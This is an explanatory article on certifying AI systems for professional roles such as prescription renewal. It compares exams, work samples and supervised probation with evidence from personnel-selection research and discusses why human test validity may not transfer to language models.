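# Certifying AI Systems for Professional Roles: Exams, Work Samples and Supervised Probation

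## What it means to certify an AI system for a job

An accountable body certifies an AI system for a professional role by formally finding it fit for that role under stated conditions. Professions have long made such findings about people. Doctors sit licensing exams and work for years under supervision. Lawyers sit a bar exam or, in some places, submit a portfolio of supervised work instead. Regulators and researchers now discuss whether AI systems that do clinical or legal work should qualify by similar steps. For about a century, psychologists who study hiring have compared people's test results with their later job performance.

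In October 2025 Utah agreed to let an AI system renew prescriptions. The system belongs to Doctronic, which runs an online health assistant. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) describes its task. A patient proves who they are, photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and lab tests. The system then sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or hands the case to a physician. At the start, a physician checks every renewal before it goes out. The system may not start a new drug, alter a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. The drugs it may renew range from vitamin D to apixaban, a blood thinner, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeat.

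Much of this work is routine. Doctronic argued in its proposal that clinicians often renew a prescription without contacting the patient, or after asking a standard set of questions. The American College of Physicians, a society of internal medicine doctors, objected in a letter to the chair of Utah's medical licensing board that renewals are often harder than they look. The right decision can depend on lab results, drug interactions, or whether the patient has been taking the drug, and a refill request sometimes leads a doctor to notice that a condition is getting worse. Both descriptions can be true. A system that approved every request would be right about all the routine ones but would fail the patients whom the checks are meant to protect.

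The certifier must judge whether, over the next several thousand ordinary requests for the drugs on that list, the system will renew and stop where a competent clinician would, often enough to act alone. This is a narrower question than whether the system is good at medicine. The *scope of practice* is the list of tasks, cases and degrees of independence that a certificate covers, which here means the drugs, the kinds of request and the permission to act alone. The *comparator* is the person, panel or existing service whose performance the system must match, which here is the competent clinician. On the day of the decision, the certifier has only test results and perhaps some supervised cases from which to forecast the system's performance.

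### Certificates, licences, approvals and rankings

Under its agreement with Doctronic, Utah's licensing division promises only that it will not enforce the rules against unlicensed practice while the company keeps to the terms. The state does not endorse or approve Doctronic's system under the agreement, and it has not certified the system or set out to do so.

*Certification* is the finding that a system is fit for a job. A *licence* goes further because it is legal permission to do work that is otherwise forbidden, and it may rest on that finding. American usage also separates the two by issuer. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently asked questions about data on certifications and licenses*, a certification comes from a non-governmental body after an exam and gives no legal authority to work, while a licence comes from a government agency and does give that authority. Both expire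 unless renewed. Under the definitions in the National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022), certification restricts who may use a title, and a licence also restricts who may do the work. For AI, keeping the finding separate from the permission matters more than who issues them. A private body, a hospital network or a state agency could make the finding, but only a body with the state's authority can grant the permission.

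Medicine already separates a general licence from certification in a specialty. An American medical licence covers the general practice of medicine, whatever the doctor's specialty, as the Federation of State Medical Boards' *About Physician Licensure* explains, so the licence alone would let a psychiatrist remove an appendix. Specialty boards certify surgeons separately, and most doctors get a specialty certificate, partly because hospitals look for one before letting them practise there. The broad licence is tolerable because hospitals and doctors' own judgment limit what each doctor does. A certifier of AI systems has less reason to count on either, and would have to write down the limits on what a system may do.

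In England, by contrast, the Solicitors Regulation Authority has authorised a law firm that uses an AI system, but has not certified the model itself. The firm, Garfield.Law, uses the system to help small businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. According to the regulator's *SRA approves first AI-driven law firm*, named solicitors remain responsible for all the system's outputs, and the firm must carry insurance. The regulator also checked the firm's processes, including its precautions against invented case law.

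Product approval is closer to certification, and the two are easily confused. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical software, it judges whether a product is safe and effective for the use its maker intends. *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes this process as best suited to a single manufacturer's tool with a narrow task, such as classifying lung lesions. A generative system can do many things, and its underlying model, adaptations and plug-ins may come from different companies. MedTech Dive reported in 2026 that no medical device on the market yet used generative AI in a regulated way. Certification instead starts from the role, including which patients and decisions it covers and who is on hand when the system stops. The distinction is not sharp, and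 a sensible certification scheme might require product approval as one condition.

A benchmark ranking is much weaker than any of these. It orders systems by their scores on a shared set of questions, but the top system may still be unfit for the job, or every system on the list may be fit. Nobody is accountable for the ranking if the top system harms a patient. Even a direct comparison with clinicians can test different work from the role. Doctronic's proposal to Utah cited a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits in which the AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The result is encouraging, but the company's chief executive was among the study's authors, and the job in Utah is renewing prescriptions rather than treating urgent-care patients.

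### How doctors and lawyers qualify

Future doctors in the United States take a national licensing exam in several parts, usually the first two before leaving medical school and the last during residency, the supervised training that follows. Every state board requires at least one year of residency for a full licence, and some require two or three. The Federation of State Medical Boards counts 41 boards that issue residents a training licence, which lets them treat real patients within a supervised programme. Many boards also send people who fail the exam for more training before they try again, and cap the number of attempts because some candidates would pass by luck if they could try enough times. The same risk applies to AI systems, since a developer can run a practice test a thousand times in a morning.

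Most American lawyers qualify by passing a bar exam. Many states use the same one, the Uniform Bar Examination, but each sets its own *cut score*, the minimum passing score. The National Conference of Bar Examiners' *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction* lists the July 2026 cut scores as 260 in Alabama and 270 in Texas. A candidate who scored 265 would have passed in Alabama but failed in Texas. The exam alone doesn't determine the cut score, so whoever sets it must decide how much risk to accept.

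A new version of the exam, which 2,640 people completed that month, covers client counselling and negotiation as well as legal research and writing. Its designers based its content on a nationwide study of what new lawyers do, according to the National Conference of Bar Examiners' *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026).

England and Wales use a longer sequence. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Questions and answers* lists a degree or its equivalent, two exams (SQE1 and SQE2), two years of legal work confirmed by a solicitor or the firm's compliance officer, and a character check. SQE1 tests legal knowledge with multiple-choice questions. SQE2 tests practical legal skills in written and oral exercises.

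Oregon lets law graduates qualify without taking the bar exam. According to the Oregon State Bar's *SPPE Home*, they instead work 675 hours under a supervising attorney and build a portfolio of eight pieces of written work, two client interactions and two negotiations. The state's bar examiners grade the portfolio, so the supervising attorney does not make the final decision. A candidate whose work falls short may submit more until it meets the requirement.

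### What each stage shows, and who bears the risk

These routes combine three kinds of evidence. An *exam* is a set of standard questions, with an answer key or rubric, that candidates answer outside real work. For AI, this is an exam-style benchmark. A *work sample* is a trial on tasks from the job, or close copies of them, that qualified judges grade. *Supervised probation* is a period of real work in which a professional reviews the candidate's decisions, checking fewer of them as evidence accumulates. SQE2 is close to a pure work sample. Oregon's portfolio is a work sample that candidates assemble during supervised probation.

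For the prescription system, an exam might consist of 500 questions about doses and interactions. Every candidate system would answer the same questions, so their scores would be comparable, and grading would cost little. But the exam wouldn't test whether a system notices when its knowledge applies. A system can know that two drugs interact and still miss that a patient takes both, because the patient mentioned one only in passing. A work sample would come closer to testing this. The system would handle 500 past requests, including their blurred photographs and vague answers, and physicians would grade what it did with each. This takes far more expert time than an exam, and someone has to choose the 500 cases well.

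Both tests mostly measure *maximum performance*, what a candidate can do during a short period of observation. A certifier cares more about *typical performance*, how well the candidate does on average in ordinary work, and supervised probation comes closest to showing it. Probation also exposes the candidate to requests that nobody thought to put in a test. But it is slow. At 20 hours a week, the minimum Oregon sets for employers, 675 hours takes about 34 weeks, and a rare kind of error may not appear in that time.

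More realistic assessments cost more, as the fees partly show. Candidates pay £2,006 for SQE1 and £3,086 for SQE2 in 2026/27, according to the Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Report on the fourth full year of the Solicitors Qualifying Examination (SQE)* (2026). Oregon's initial fee is only $1,000, but the employer bears most of the expense, paying the candidate at least what other recent graduates earn and giving up a qualified attorney's time.

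A good reason to put the cheap test first is that it can screen out most of the candidates who will fail before anyone has to run an oral exercise. In 2025, 60% of first-time candidates passed SQE1 in January and 46% in July, while overall pass rates at the four SQE2 sittings in the same report ranged from 75% to 82%. Passing SQE1 also seems to predict passing SQE2. Candidates who had passed SQE1 went on to pass SQE2 at rates of 79% to 85%, against 47% to 62% for those whom transitional rules excused from SQE1. Some of that gap probably reflects who the excused candidates were, since they came through an older course that prepared people to be trainees. SQE2 also draws on the legal knowledge that SQE1 tests, so the two results would be correlated even if neither exam measured much about how well someone practises law.

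An exam puts no one at risk while it is under way, and neither does a work sample that uses old cases. The risk to the public comes later, if an unfit system passes (a *false pass*). Probation exposes real people to risk from the first day, and how much depends on when the system's work is reviewed. A physician who checks a prescription renewal before it reaches the pharmacy can stop a mistake, but a check a week later can only detect it, perhaps after the patient has already noticed.

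Someone also has to be responsible for the mistakes that aren't caught. The Oregon State Bar's *The Oregon Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination* requires the supervising attorney to take personal professional responsibility for supervising the candidate, and the employer to arrange liability insurance unless an exemption applies. If the insurance lapses, the candidate's provisional licence stops automatically. An AI system has no career to lose and cannot buy insurance, so a company or a person must take on these responsibilities in any probation for software.

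In November 2025, Eric Bressman and three co-authors, all physicians or health-policy scholars, applied this model to AI. They proposed in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that AI systems pass "national board examinations" and then a supervised "residency". In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a similar idea in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The idea is a competency assessment that would combine benchmark tests with confirmation in clinical use. The paper proposes no change of policy.

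### Predictor, criterion and validity coefficient

Whether a test belongs in such a scheme depends on how well it predicts job performance. Personnel psychologists call a test given before the job a *predictor*, and the measure of job performance they check it against the *criterion*. The *validity coefficient* is the correlation between the two in a given group of candidates, and it ranges from −1 to 1. A coefficient of 1 means that job performance rises in a straight line with the test score, and 0 means that the two have no linear relationship.

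Suppose five AI systems take an exam on prescribing, and each then handles 100 prescription renewals, which a panel of physicians judges. The numbers are invented.

| System | Exam score (predictor) | Correct decisions per 100 renewals (criterion) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 92 |
| B | 75 | 96 |
| C | 80 | 91 |
| D | 85 | 97 |
| E | 90 | 94 |

Write x for the exam score and y for the correct decisions. The averages are 80 and 94, and the coefficient is

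r = Σ(x − 80)(y − 94) / √[Σ(x − 80)² × Σ(y − 94)²] = 25 / √(250 × 26) ≈ 0.31.

Higher exam scores are only loosely associated with better work here. Suppose the job requires 95 correct decisions in 100 and the certifier sets the passing score at 85. System D passes and meets the job's requirement. System E has the highest exam score but is a false pass, because it falls short of the requirement on the job. System B fails the exam even though it would have done the job well.

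The coefficient also depends on which systems are tested. Without system A, it drops from 0.31 to exactly zero, even though the exam and the other four systems are the same. Five systems are far too few for a reliable coefficient, but the same effect occurs in larger groups.

A validity coefficient also doesn't show whether a system is good enough. If every system in the table made ten fewer correct decisions, r would still be 0.31, but none of them would come near 95. The coefficient measures how well the exam ranks candidates, which is most of what an employer choosing among applicants wants to know. A certifier may have only one system to judge, and so also needs evidence of how many correct decisions a given exam score corresponds to.

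## How well exams, work samples and trial periods predict human job performance

The coefficient of 0.31 for the five invented AI systems is realistic for a test of people. The better tests that employers give before hiring correlate with later job performance at roughly 0.3 to 0.4.

A single study rarely establishes the size of such a correlation. The US Employment Service ran more than 700 studies of one ability test over several decades, averaging 75 people per study in the earlier set and 146 in the later one. Psychologists therefore combine studies in a *meta-analysis*, which averages the coefficients and usually gives larger studies more weight. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarised the meta-analyses for 19 kinds of predictor, and their figures became the standard ones. In 2022 Sackett, Zhang and colleagues re-examined the evidence in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of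 Validity in Personnel Selection* and concluded that many of those figures were too high. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sets the old and new estimates side by side.

| Predictor | Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | Sackett and colleagues, 2022–23 | Value that about 90% of settings should exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | .51 | .42 | .18 |
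| Job knowledge tests | .48 | .40 | .23 |
| Work samples | .54 | .33 | .21 |
| General mental ability tests | .51 | .31 | .13 |
| Years of experience | .18 | .07 | −.07 |
| Job tryouts | .44 | no estimate | no estimate |

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same planned questions and the interviewer scores the answers by a fixed scheme. Job knowledge tests are the method in the table most like a professional exam, although medical and bar exams have their own research literature. A job tryout is a trial period, so it is most like supervised probation.

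The estimate for mental ability has since fallen again. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (Sackett, Demeke and colleagues, 2024) pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found an average observed correlation of .16, or .22 after corrections. One guess at the reason, which Sackett and colleagues reported in 2023, is that fewer people now work in manufacturing, where good performance mostly meant the quantity and quality of output, while supervisors elsewhere also rate teamwork. But ability seems to matter more in complex jobs, and many jobs have become more complex, so one could also argue that the correlation should have risen.

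### Correcting for unreliable ratings

Each estimate in the table is an observed correlation that meta-analysts have adjusted upwards. The first adjustment corrects for errors in the measure of job performance.

In most of these studies the criterion is a supervisor's rating, and two supervisors who rate the same employee often disagree. The correlation between their ratings, called interrater reliability, is only about .5 or .6. Even a perfect test could not correlate perfectly with such a noisy measure. To estimate how well the test would predict performance measured without error, psychologists divide the observed correlation by the square root of the criterion's reliability:

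corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of the criterion)

Schmidt and Hunter's figure for mental ability came from Hunter's 1983 analysis of the Employment Service studies. The average observed correlation in jobs of medium complexity was .28, and Hunter assumed a reliability of .60. Correcting for this reliability gives .28 / √.60 ≈ .36.

Both numbers are useful, but for different purposes. A company that wants to know how well the test predicts its supervisors' ratings should use .28. The .36 figure estimates something nobody has observed directly. Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, calls the use of corrected validities in selection "a dubious practice", even after the downward revision.

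The size of the correction depends on the reliability the analyst assumes. Some meta-analysts use .52, which raises a correlation by 39%, whereas .60 raises it by 29%. Sackett and colleagues used .60 unless a meta-analysis had estimated reliability from its own studies, because they didn't want one predictor to rank above another merely because analysts had made different assumptions. Using .52 would have raised their estimates by .02 on average, so this choice explains little of the fall in estimates since 1998.

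### Correcting for range restriction

The second correction matters more. An employer can compare test scores with job performance only for the people it hired. If it hired the high scorers, the low scorers are missing from the data, and the correlation shrinks, as it did when system A dropped out of the earlier example. This effect, called *range restriction*, occurs because the people studied vary less than the full pool of applicants.

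To undo it, an analyst needs the ratio U, which is the standard deviation of scores among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among those hired. The usual formula is

R = rU / √[1 + r²(U² − 1)]

where r is the correlation among those hired and R is the estimate for all applicants. Hunter put U at about 1.5. Starting from .36, the top line is .36 × 1.5 = .54, and the bottom line is √(1 + .13 × 1.25) ≈ 1.08, so R is about .50. Hunter's published figure of .51 agrees to within rounding. The two corrections together nearly doubled the observed .28, and about two thirds of the increase came from the second.

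Nobody in this dispute objects to the formula. The argument is over what value of U to put into it.

A *predictive* study tests applicants and later measures the performance of those hired. Researchers can calculate U from such a study because they have scores for everyone who applied. A *concurrent* study tests people who already work there, so it has no applicant scores. About 80% of the studies in these meta-analyses are concurrent. Meta-analysts commonly took the average U from the few predictive studies that reported one and applied it to all the rest.

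That is a mistake if the amount of restriction differs between the two kinds of study, and there is good reason to think it does. Employees in a concurrent study were almost never hired using the test under study. Their employer chose them some other way, perhaps by interview, so their test scores vary less than applicants' scores only to the extent that test scores correlate with interview results.

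Suppose a firm hires the top half of its applicants, and the standard deviation of test scores among applicants is 1. If the firm chose people by the test itself, the standard deviation among those hired is .60, and U = 1 / .60 = 1.67. If it chose them by an interview that correlates .50 with the test, the standard deviation is

√[1 − .50² × (1 − .60²)] = √.84 ≈ .92

and U is only 1.09. Applied to a correlation of .36, the first U gives .54 and the second gives about .39. (Indirect restriction of this kind has its own formula, but the answer here is nearly the same.) In a pool with four concurrent studies for every predictive one, the right average would be about .42. Applying the larger U to every study would give .54.

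The example favors the old practice. Sackett and colleagues looked for correlations between different kinds of selection method and found none much above .50 and many far lower. They also showed that errors in the test scores weaken indirect restriction further.

A European meta-analysis of mental ability tests had information on range restriction for 20 of its 120 studies. It used an average U of 1.61 to raise the observed correlation from .29 to .62, although 78% of the studies had tested current employees.

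Some analysts inferred other values of U from the share of applicants that firms hired, rather than from applicants' scores. This method assumes that firms hired on test scores alone. Sackett and colleagues checked it against admissions data from 174 American colleges, which made offers to 62% of applicants on average. At that rate, the method implies a U of 1.54 for scores on the SAT admissions test, but the measured value was 1.2.

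One meta-analysis of interviews assumed that firms in the concurrent studies had hired 5% of applicants, though its own figures for the predictive studies implied about 50%. I see no reason why range restriction would be so much more severe in the concurrent studies, where nobody measured it.

Sackett and colleagues did not correct for range restriction where they found no sound basis for estimating U. They accept that this leaves some estimates slightly low, and prefer a small, known underestimate to an overestimate that might be large.

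### Why each estimate fell

The new rule accounts for most of the fall in the estimate of how well mental ability predicts job performance. Without Hunter's second correction, the estimate drops from .51 to .36. Including jobs of every complexity and adding the Employment Service's later studies, along with the European and British ones, brings the overall average down to .31.

Earlier corrections raised the validity estimate for structured interviews from an observed .28 to .37 and then to .51. The second correction used values of U from 14 of 245 studies. Sackett and colleagues left out that correction and combined the .37 with their estimate of .45 from a newer meta-analysis to get .42.

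The estimated validity of work samples fell the most, from .54 to .33, because the new figure comes from a different source. The old one came from a 1974 narrative review, while the new one comes from a 2005 meta-analysis of 54 studies and 10,469 people, with an average observed correlation of .26. The drop was unrelated to range restriction, which the meta-analysis also did not correct for because all but one of its studies were concurrent.

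The estimate for job knowledge tests also has a new source: 59 studies of tests written for the job in question, with an observed average of .31, or .40 after the first correction. The meta-analysis of those studies had then raised the figure to .62 using U values from an earlier paper, where they had been made up to illustrate the arithmetic.

The old figure for experience came from comparing employees who had spent longer and shorter periods in their current job. Employers want to know how well relevant experience before hiring predicts performance, which the new figure of .07 measures.

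### The dispute over the revision

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenged the decision to leave concurrent studies uncorrected for range restriction. They described conditions under which the range of employees' scores would be substantially restricted even though the employer never used the test. This can happen when a firm hires on one reasoning test and researchers then try out another, because scores on the second will show much of the restriction of the first.

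Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) replied in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* that they favour correction whenever the necessary information exists. They disagreed about how often indirect restriction has a meaningful effect. By their calculations, it does so only when the original selection method correlates above .70 with the new test and the employer hired no more than about a tenth of applicants. They think it implausible that the average study in these meta-analyses met both conditions.

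Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, argues that employers select for cognitive ability even when they don't test it. Interviewers notice who reasons well, and many jobs require a degree. People also move towards jobs that suit their abilities, so ability varies less within an occupation than in the general population.

The point about interviews and degrees is fair, but Sackett and colleagues already tried to bound this kind of indirect range restriction. The point about occupations is weaker than it seems, because if people sort themselves into occupations before they apply, the applicants are alike too, and an employer choosing among them has no use for a correlation in the general population.

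Kulikowski also objects that the 1998 figure was for jobs of medium complexity, whereas the new one mixes all levels. The comparison is uneven, but the difference is small. The average observed correlation in the older Employment Service studies was .28 for medium-complexity jobs and .25 for all jobs.

Other critics point to older reviews in which predictive and concurrent studies produced similar observed correlations. If range restriction were much greater in predictive studies, their correlations should be lower. The similarity is evidence against the revision, but it isn't decisive because the designs differ in other ways. For example, current employees who take a test for research may not try as hard as applicants who want the job, which could lower the concurrent correlations by a similar amount.

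Hunter's own evidence is the hardest to interpret. Hunter found that the spread of scores within each study was .67 of the spread among employees pooled across all jobs. Sackett and colleagues reply that a pool of all workers is more varied than the applicants for one job. But when Sackett and a co-author measured that difference in 1994, it was only about 10%. Reducing the pooled spread by 10% lowers U, the inverse of Hunter's ratio, from 1.5 to 1.34, which would still raise the correlation of .36 to about .46. However, 264 later studies with comparable procedures gave a ratio of .94, which would raise the correlation only to .38.

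The older data are consistent with a higher figure than Sackett and colleagues chose, but the later data support theirs. Their upper limit for mental ability is .36, which assumes the lower reliability and the strongest indirect range restriction they considered plausible. The outcome matters less to a certifier than the intensity of the debate suggests, because the work sample estimate never depended on a range correction. The job knowledge estimate could be higher than .40, but nobody has measured how much higher.

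### What a coefficient means in odds

A correlation of .33 is hard to picture. Suppose that test scores and job performance are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and the two are linearly related. The chance that someone who scores above the median also performs above the median is then

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the angle in radians. At r = 0 the chance is 50%, the same as a coin toss, and at r = 1 it is 100%. For a work sample at .33 it is about 61%, and for a structured interview at .42 it is about 64%. The old work sample figure of .54 implied 68%. The .22 for mental ability in this century's studies gives 57%, and the .07 for experience gives 52%.

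A work sample that correlates with job performance at r = .33 can be useful to an employer that hires many people. For every thousand people it hires from the top half of scorers, the employer gets about a hundred more above-median performers than if it hired at random, though about 390 of the thousand will still perform below the median. The risk is lower for very high scorers, but a candidate two standard deviations above the average, in the top 2 or 3%, still has roughly a 24% chance of performing below the median.

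Someone can perform below the median and still be fit for the job. Suppose the worst 10 of every 100 candidates are unfit, and the certifier passes the top half on a test with a validity of .33. About 3 of the 50 who pass will be unfit, so the proportion of unfit people falls from 10% to between 5 and 6%. But the certifier will also turn away about 43 of the 90 candidates who would have done the job adequately. A test of this strength is worth using as one piece of evidence, but I would not let anyone practise alone because of it.

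### How much the results vary

Validity also varies widely around these averages. Structured interviews have a mean validity of .42, but 80% of settings should fall between .18 and .66, even after excluding the variation that small samples would produce by chance. In odds, that range is about 56% to 73%. One organisation's structured interviews could therefore predict performance much better than another's.

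Some of the variation comes from differences in quality. Sackett and colleagues give the example of assessment centres, where trained observers watch candidates work through simulated management tasks. Ratings from teams that included both psychologists and managers predicted performance better than ratings from either group alone. Work samples range from .21 to about .45, a narrower range than for interviews, so a cautious employer might prefer them despite their lower average.

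Ranking predictors by their average correlations with job performance is also risky because studies measure performance differently. Some may cover only the main tasks, while others include helping colleagues or breaking rules. In separate meta-analyses, mental ability tests had a higher correlation with performance (.51) than assessment centres (.37). A later analysis used only studies in which the same people took both and were judged on the same measure of performance. In that analysis, assessment centres had the higher correlation, at .44 against .22 for ability tests.

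The table does not show that an exam predicts better than a work sample. The gap between .40 for exams and .33 for work samples is small, and the two figures come from different jobs and different measures of performance. A direct comparison would need the same candidates to take both.

### Samples and signs

In 1968 the psychologists Paul Wernimont and John Campbell distinguished between tests that are *signs* of an underlying trait, such as a reasoning test for a paralegal, and tests that are *samples* of the behaviour the job requires, such as asking the paralegal to find the error in a lease. This distinction helps to explain the order of the table. According to the National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991), Wernimont and Campbell advised employers to look through an applicant's past work for examples of the required behaviour and, if there were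 none, to set a work sample or simulation.

After the 2023 update, the five strongest predictors of job performance were all specific to the job: structured interviews, job knowledge tests, work samples, assessment centres, and biographical questionnaires with scoring fitted to performance data. Personality tests also predict performance better when they ask about work. Conscientiousness has a correlation of .25 with performance when the questions concern behaviour at work, and about .2 when they concern behaviour in general.

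In the 2022 estimates, work samples predict job performance only slightly better than mental ability tests, at .33 against .31. The gap is wide only if the mental ability figure is the .22 from this century's studies, and nobody has updated the work sample figure in the same way. If employers now judge performance more broadly, that figure might have fallen too.

Hough and Oswald argue in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence* that a test predicts well when it measures the same things as the criterion, whatever its format. For example, tests of how applicants would handle interpersonal situations predicted performance in medical schools oriented towards patient care but not in those oriented towards basic science. Job knowledge tests fit the same pattern, with an average observed correlation of .31 for tests written for the job but only .22 once the meta-analysts included irrelevant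 ones, such as mechanical aptitude tests for stenographers.

Hough and Oswald also acknowledge evidence against their view. A 2022 meta-analysis found that matching tests of narrow mental abilities to a job's tasks made no substantial difference to validity. A possible reason is that even the specific performance ratings were too broad for such narrow tests.

Work samples suit candidates who can already do the job, as people seeking a professional licence normally can. They are less useful to employers that plan to train people after hiring them, because those candidates have little relevant work to sample. Ability tests remain important in such cases because they have long predicted success in training.

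Most employers combine several tests, and the revision lowered validity estimates less for combinations than for single tests. Sackett and colleagues calculated that a weighted combination of six predictors, including structured interviews, integrity tests and mental ability, had a validity of .66 with the old estimates and .61 with the new ones. Removing mental ability lowered the validity by .20 with the old estimates, but by only .05 with the new ones. *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* (2024) similarly concludes that leaving out ability tests generally has little or no effect on validity, and substantially reduces the gap in hiring rates between Black and white applicants. The six predictors do not include a job knowledge test, a work sample or a job tryout, so these results do not measure the combined validity of the three stages.

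### The evidence on job tryouts

The trial period has the weakest evidence of the three stages. The 1998 summary gave job tryouts a validity of .44, higher than the revised figure for any predictor in the table. Schmidt and Hunter took the .44 from a 1984 review by John Hunter and Ronda Hunter, who had taken it from a 1972 technical report by Marvin Dunnette on selection in the petroleum industry.

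For job tryouts, Sackett and colleagues could find only a mean from a 1972 report, with no information about the procedure, how many studies or people it covered, or how much the results varied. They therefore left job tryouts out of their ranking. The 1998 figure for job knowledge tests came from the same report, so two of the best-known estimates in the field rested on a single report about one industry.

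Two other high figures from the 1984 review also have weak support. The .49 for ratings by colleagues included many correlations with supervisors' ratings of traits, such as emotional adjustment, rather than of job performance. The .45 for a method of scoring applicants' past achievements came from five studies in a government report that Sackett and colleagues could not obtain.

No newer meta-analysis seems to have replaced the .44 estimate for job tryouts. In 2022, Sackett and colleagues listed tryouts among seven procedures with no new analyses, and neither their 2023 update nor the 2024 work on combinations of procedures includes tryouts.

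Tryouts are hard to study. Employers normally dismiss the people who do worst, which causes severe direct range restriction because nobody can observe how those people would have performed later. The supervisor who judges the tryout may also rate later performance, so the two ratings can agree because the same person made both.

It is still reasonable to expect a well-run trial period to predict performance, because it is the largest sample of the job that a candidate can provide and comes closest to showing typical performance. But this inference is based on results for other kinds of sample, and it gives certifiers no number to use. The .07 for previous experience is a reason to be wary of counting hours alone. A trial period can inform the decision only if someone examines the work and records how good it was.

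## Why human validity figures do not carry over directly to AI

Scores on job knowledge tests correlate at about .40 with people's job performance. A certifier can expect an exam on prescribing to predict AI systems' prescribing about equally well only if the systems differ from one another in much the same way as human applicants do, the exam measures the same thing in a system as in a person, and that thing matters as much for the job. Each of these assumptions can fail even if the others hold.

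### Which group of candidates

An employer who borrows a published validity coefficient assumes that its own applicants resemble the people in the studies. For AI systems, nobody has settled what the group of candidates is. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but that developers built many of them from a few base models. The list therefore contains far fewer than 4,500 independent candidates. It is also unclear whether a model is one candidate or many, because its answers change with the instructions it receives. A certifier can settle this by defining the candidate as the model together with its instructions and tools, as the clinic will run it.

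The validity coefficient can change a great deal depending on which AI models are compared. Across all models released in the last three years, exam scores and job performance would probably correlate strongly, because newer models do better at nearly everything. That correlation would be little help to a clinic choosing among four systems released this autumn.

### Why exams work for people

Someone who can answer hard exam questions about drug interactions has usually spent years around patients and prescriptions, and has learned to read a chart, notice a confused answer and ask for help. The exam doesn't test these skills, but people who have the knowledge tend to have them too. A language model can acquire the knowledge from text without acquiring the skills.

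*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this argument. It treats an understanding of a concept as a rule that sorts examples into valid and invalid ones. People misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. For example, a student who thinks that grapefruit juice speeds up the breakdown of a certain drug, when it actually slows it down, will miss every question that depends on this. An examiner can therefore pick a small set of questions, called a keystone, such that any person who answers all of them correctly must have the correct rule. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that people don't, it can answer every keystone question correctly and still have the wrong rule.

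To measure how often this happens, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the time, whether they were asked to write a new example or edit an existing one. They also misclassified more than a quarter of examples, while random guessing would get half wrong. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

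Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current models would probably fail less often. The study also assumed that a person who can define a concept can apply it, but teachers who have marked student essays may doubt this.

Evidence on newer models comes from medicine, where language models already score close to the maximum on older tests of knowledge. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 real requests for advice from physicians to specialists, plus 1,000 variants written by physicians. The 24 systems in the main analysis still gave advice that could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a needed test. Multiple-choice exams are poorly suited to finding omissions because they list the options.

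These results show that AI systems with high exam scores can still perform very differently on the cases themselves. They do not show that doctors do better, since generalist physicians with an AI assistant scored lower in the same study than many of the AI systems did alone.

### Measurement invariance

Psychologists face a milder version of this problem whenever they give a test to a new group of people, for example in translation. They check for *measurement invariance*, which means that the test measures the same thing in the same way in both groups. Write X for the answer to a question, ξ for the ability behind it and g for the group. The test is invariant if

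F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every group and every level of ability y, where F is the probability distribution of the answers. Once you know a candidate's ability, in other words, learning which group they belong to tells you nothing more about how they will answer.

A common way to check this uses a linear model for each question i:

X<sub>i</sub> = α<sub>i</sub> + λ<sub>i</sub>ξ + ε<sub>i</sub>

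Here α is higher for easier questions, λ (the *loading*) measures how strongly the answer depends on the ability, and ε is noise. Researchers estimate α and λ separately in each group and compare them. For example, few doctors have seen a case of a very rare disease, so mostly the excellent ones get a question about it right, while a model trained on the medical literature may get it right whatever its clinical ability. On that question, α is higher and λ is lower for models than for doctors, and an exam full of such questions will overrate the models.

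Applying a cut score set for people to an AI system assumes invariance, meaning that the same score reflects the same competence in both. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) treats invariance as a formal requirement for interpreting a difference between people's and models' average scores as a difference in the underlying trait.

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of invariance on language models in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 50-item personality questionnaire that about a million people had answered online. It contains opposite statements, and people who agree that they are extraverted usually disagree that they are introverted, but the models tended to agree with both. On a five-point scale, the average human bias towards agreeing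 was close to zero, while the models' ranged from 0.6 to 1.5. On a second personality questionnaire, people's answers fall into five separate traits. The models' answers did not form those groups under any of the prompting methods, so the questionnaire failed the invariance check.

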